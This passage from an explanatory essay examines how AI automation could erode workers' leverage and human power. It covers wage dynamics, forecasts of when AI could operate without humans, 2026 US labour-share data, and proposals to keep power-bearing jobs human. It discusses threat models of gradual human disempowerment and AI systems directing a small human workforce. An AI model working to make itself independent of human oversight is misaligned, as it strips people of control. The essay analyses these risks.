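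Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in every 20. Everyone freed from the other 19 could take up the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At that point, a general strike would stop 20 times as much production as it would today. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

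Workers as a group might therefore have the most leverage shortly before they lose it. Higher wages won at that point would not last, but shares in the automated firms or constitutional rights that are difficult to repeal might. Workers would still have to recognise the moment and act together while millions of displaced people were available to replace them.

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems and their machines could keep running and expanding even if everyone died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) called it plausible within five to ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early performance suggested. Human bodies also repair themselves and last for decades, while a robot that breaks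 down every week is rarely worth buying.

The number of people an AI would still need matters as much as the date. Cotra asks about an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its directions. Lee thinks the AIs would need tens of millions, because so many awkward jobs are scattered around the world, from maintaining a mine in Chile to pulling cables through crawl spaces. He expects a society run this way to be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but hopes nobody would put up with it.

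If Cotra's figure is closer, the thousand people would in principle have enormous leverage and everybody else would have none, but the thousand would be few enough to pay lavishly or keep under guard. Tens of millions of people would be much harder to buy off, but also much harder to organise.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far, the data from the United States fit several explanations. Irwin and Brown report that the country has about 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI could produce this pattern by taking over office work before physical work. The researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US who calculated the shortfall caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom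 may also have contributed.

New graduates seem to be worse off. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among those most exposed to AI was initially five percentage points lower, and their earnings 13% lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations, drawing on records of how people use Anthropic's models. They estimate that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They interpret this to mean that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. If so, these workers have lost leverage even though employers still need them. However, the effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter.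 Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises in the tight job market after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be the end of that boom.

Workers are also getting a record low share of national income by two common measures. The official measure of labour's share of business output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

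AI cannot have caused most of this decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the fall came before language models were in wide use. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. But Barr saw signs that it was replacing younger workers, and warned that labour's share could keep falling if a few companies came to dominate AI.

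Labour's share of income is an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. It falls when technology companies' profits soar, even if no worker has become easier to replace.

### Power without labour leverage

People might keep control as owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to humans. On this view, power would probably end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but it concedes that people who live on wages and own no shares probably would be. Even the owners may no longer choose much, like the boards that have a veto but can't practically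 use it.

Voting is a second source of control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent because they have almost no leverage as workers, yet elected governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and they live in states that still need those workers. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if nearly everyone had as little leverage as pensioners and the police were automated.

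If votes are likely to lose power, people should use them early. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. In support, it incorrectly claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments generally give their citizens generous benefits but little political say. The real situation is a better warning than the paper's version, because a tax on AI could also give everyone a comfortable income and leave them just as powerless.

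A well-designed AI might treat people well even if they could not force it to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everybody could have an AI that represents their political interests. It also suggests that leaders with truthful AI advisers would be unlikely to let competition lead them into a disaster they could all see coming. However, an AI manager that does exactly what its owner wants is well designed from the owner's point of view, and its workers benefit only as far as the owner cares about them. People without leverage can live well, as many children do, but they depend on the continued goodwill of others.

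### Jobs that carry power

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone proposes asking which jobs people should keep so that humanity retains power, for example in politics, the economy and infrastructure. The usual case for protecting jobs, by contrast, is about the people who would lose them and gives no obvious reason to favour one job over another. Whittlestone argues that a basic income gives people money to live on but leaves open how they would have power without work. She offers the proposal as a quick thought and does not list the jobs.

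One reader replied that people can gain new abilities. Nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program a computer 500 years ago, and the reader argued that people using AI will find abilities nobody can imagine now. But the reader also worried that change might come too fast for most people to benefit. New abilities would give workers leverage only if somebody needed those abilities and AI could not soon learn them.

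A law can preserve a job without giving the workers any power. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, so petrol stations there need attendants. But the law does not make the attendants hard to replace or give them a say in what the oil companies do.

A job gives its holder power if something important stops when they refuse to do it, and if they know enough to judge when to refuse. An engineer who can cut the electricity to a data centre meets the first condition, but she meets the second only if she can find out what the computers are doing. A judge who signs whatever an AI drafts has the same weakness as a supervisor who approves every dismissal. Protecting such jobs therefore means protecting the training, time and information that go with them, which costs much more than just requiring a human to hold the post.

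Binder doubts that bans on automation can last, because the profits from automating would be enormous and factories would move to the nearest place that allowed it. This is a serious problem for rules that protect factory jobs, but less so for rules that protect judges or tax inspectors, since a country does not lose exports by keeping human judges. The pressure to automate is greatest in the armed forces, where Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. Yet soldiers who can refuse an order are among the strongest checks on a government. Rival states could agree to keep people in those posts, but each would need a way to tell whether the other's soldiers were free to refuse orders or were only carrying out an AI's instructions.
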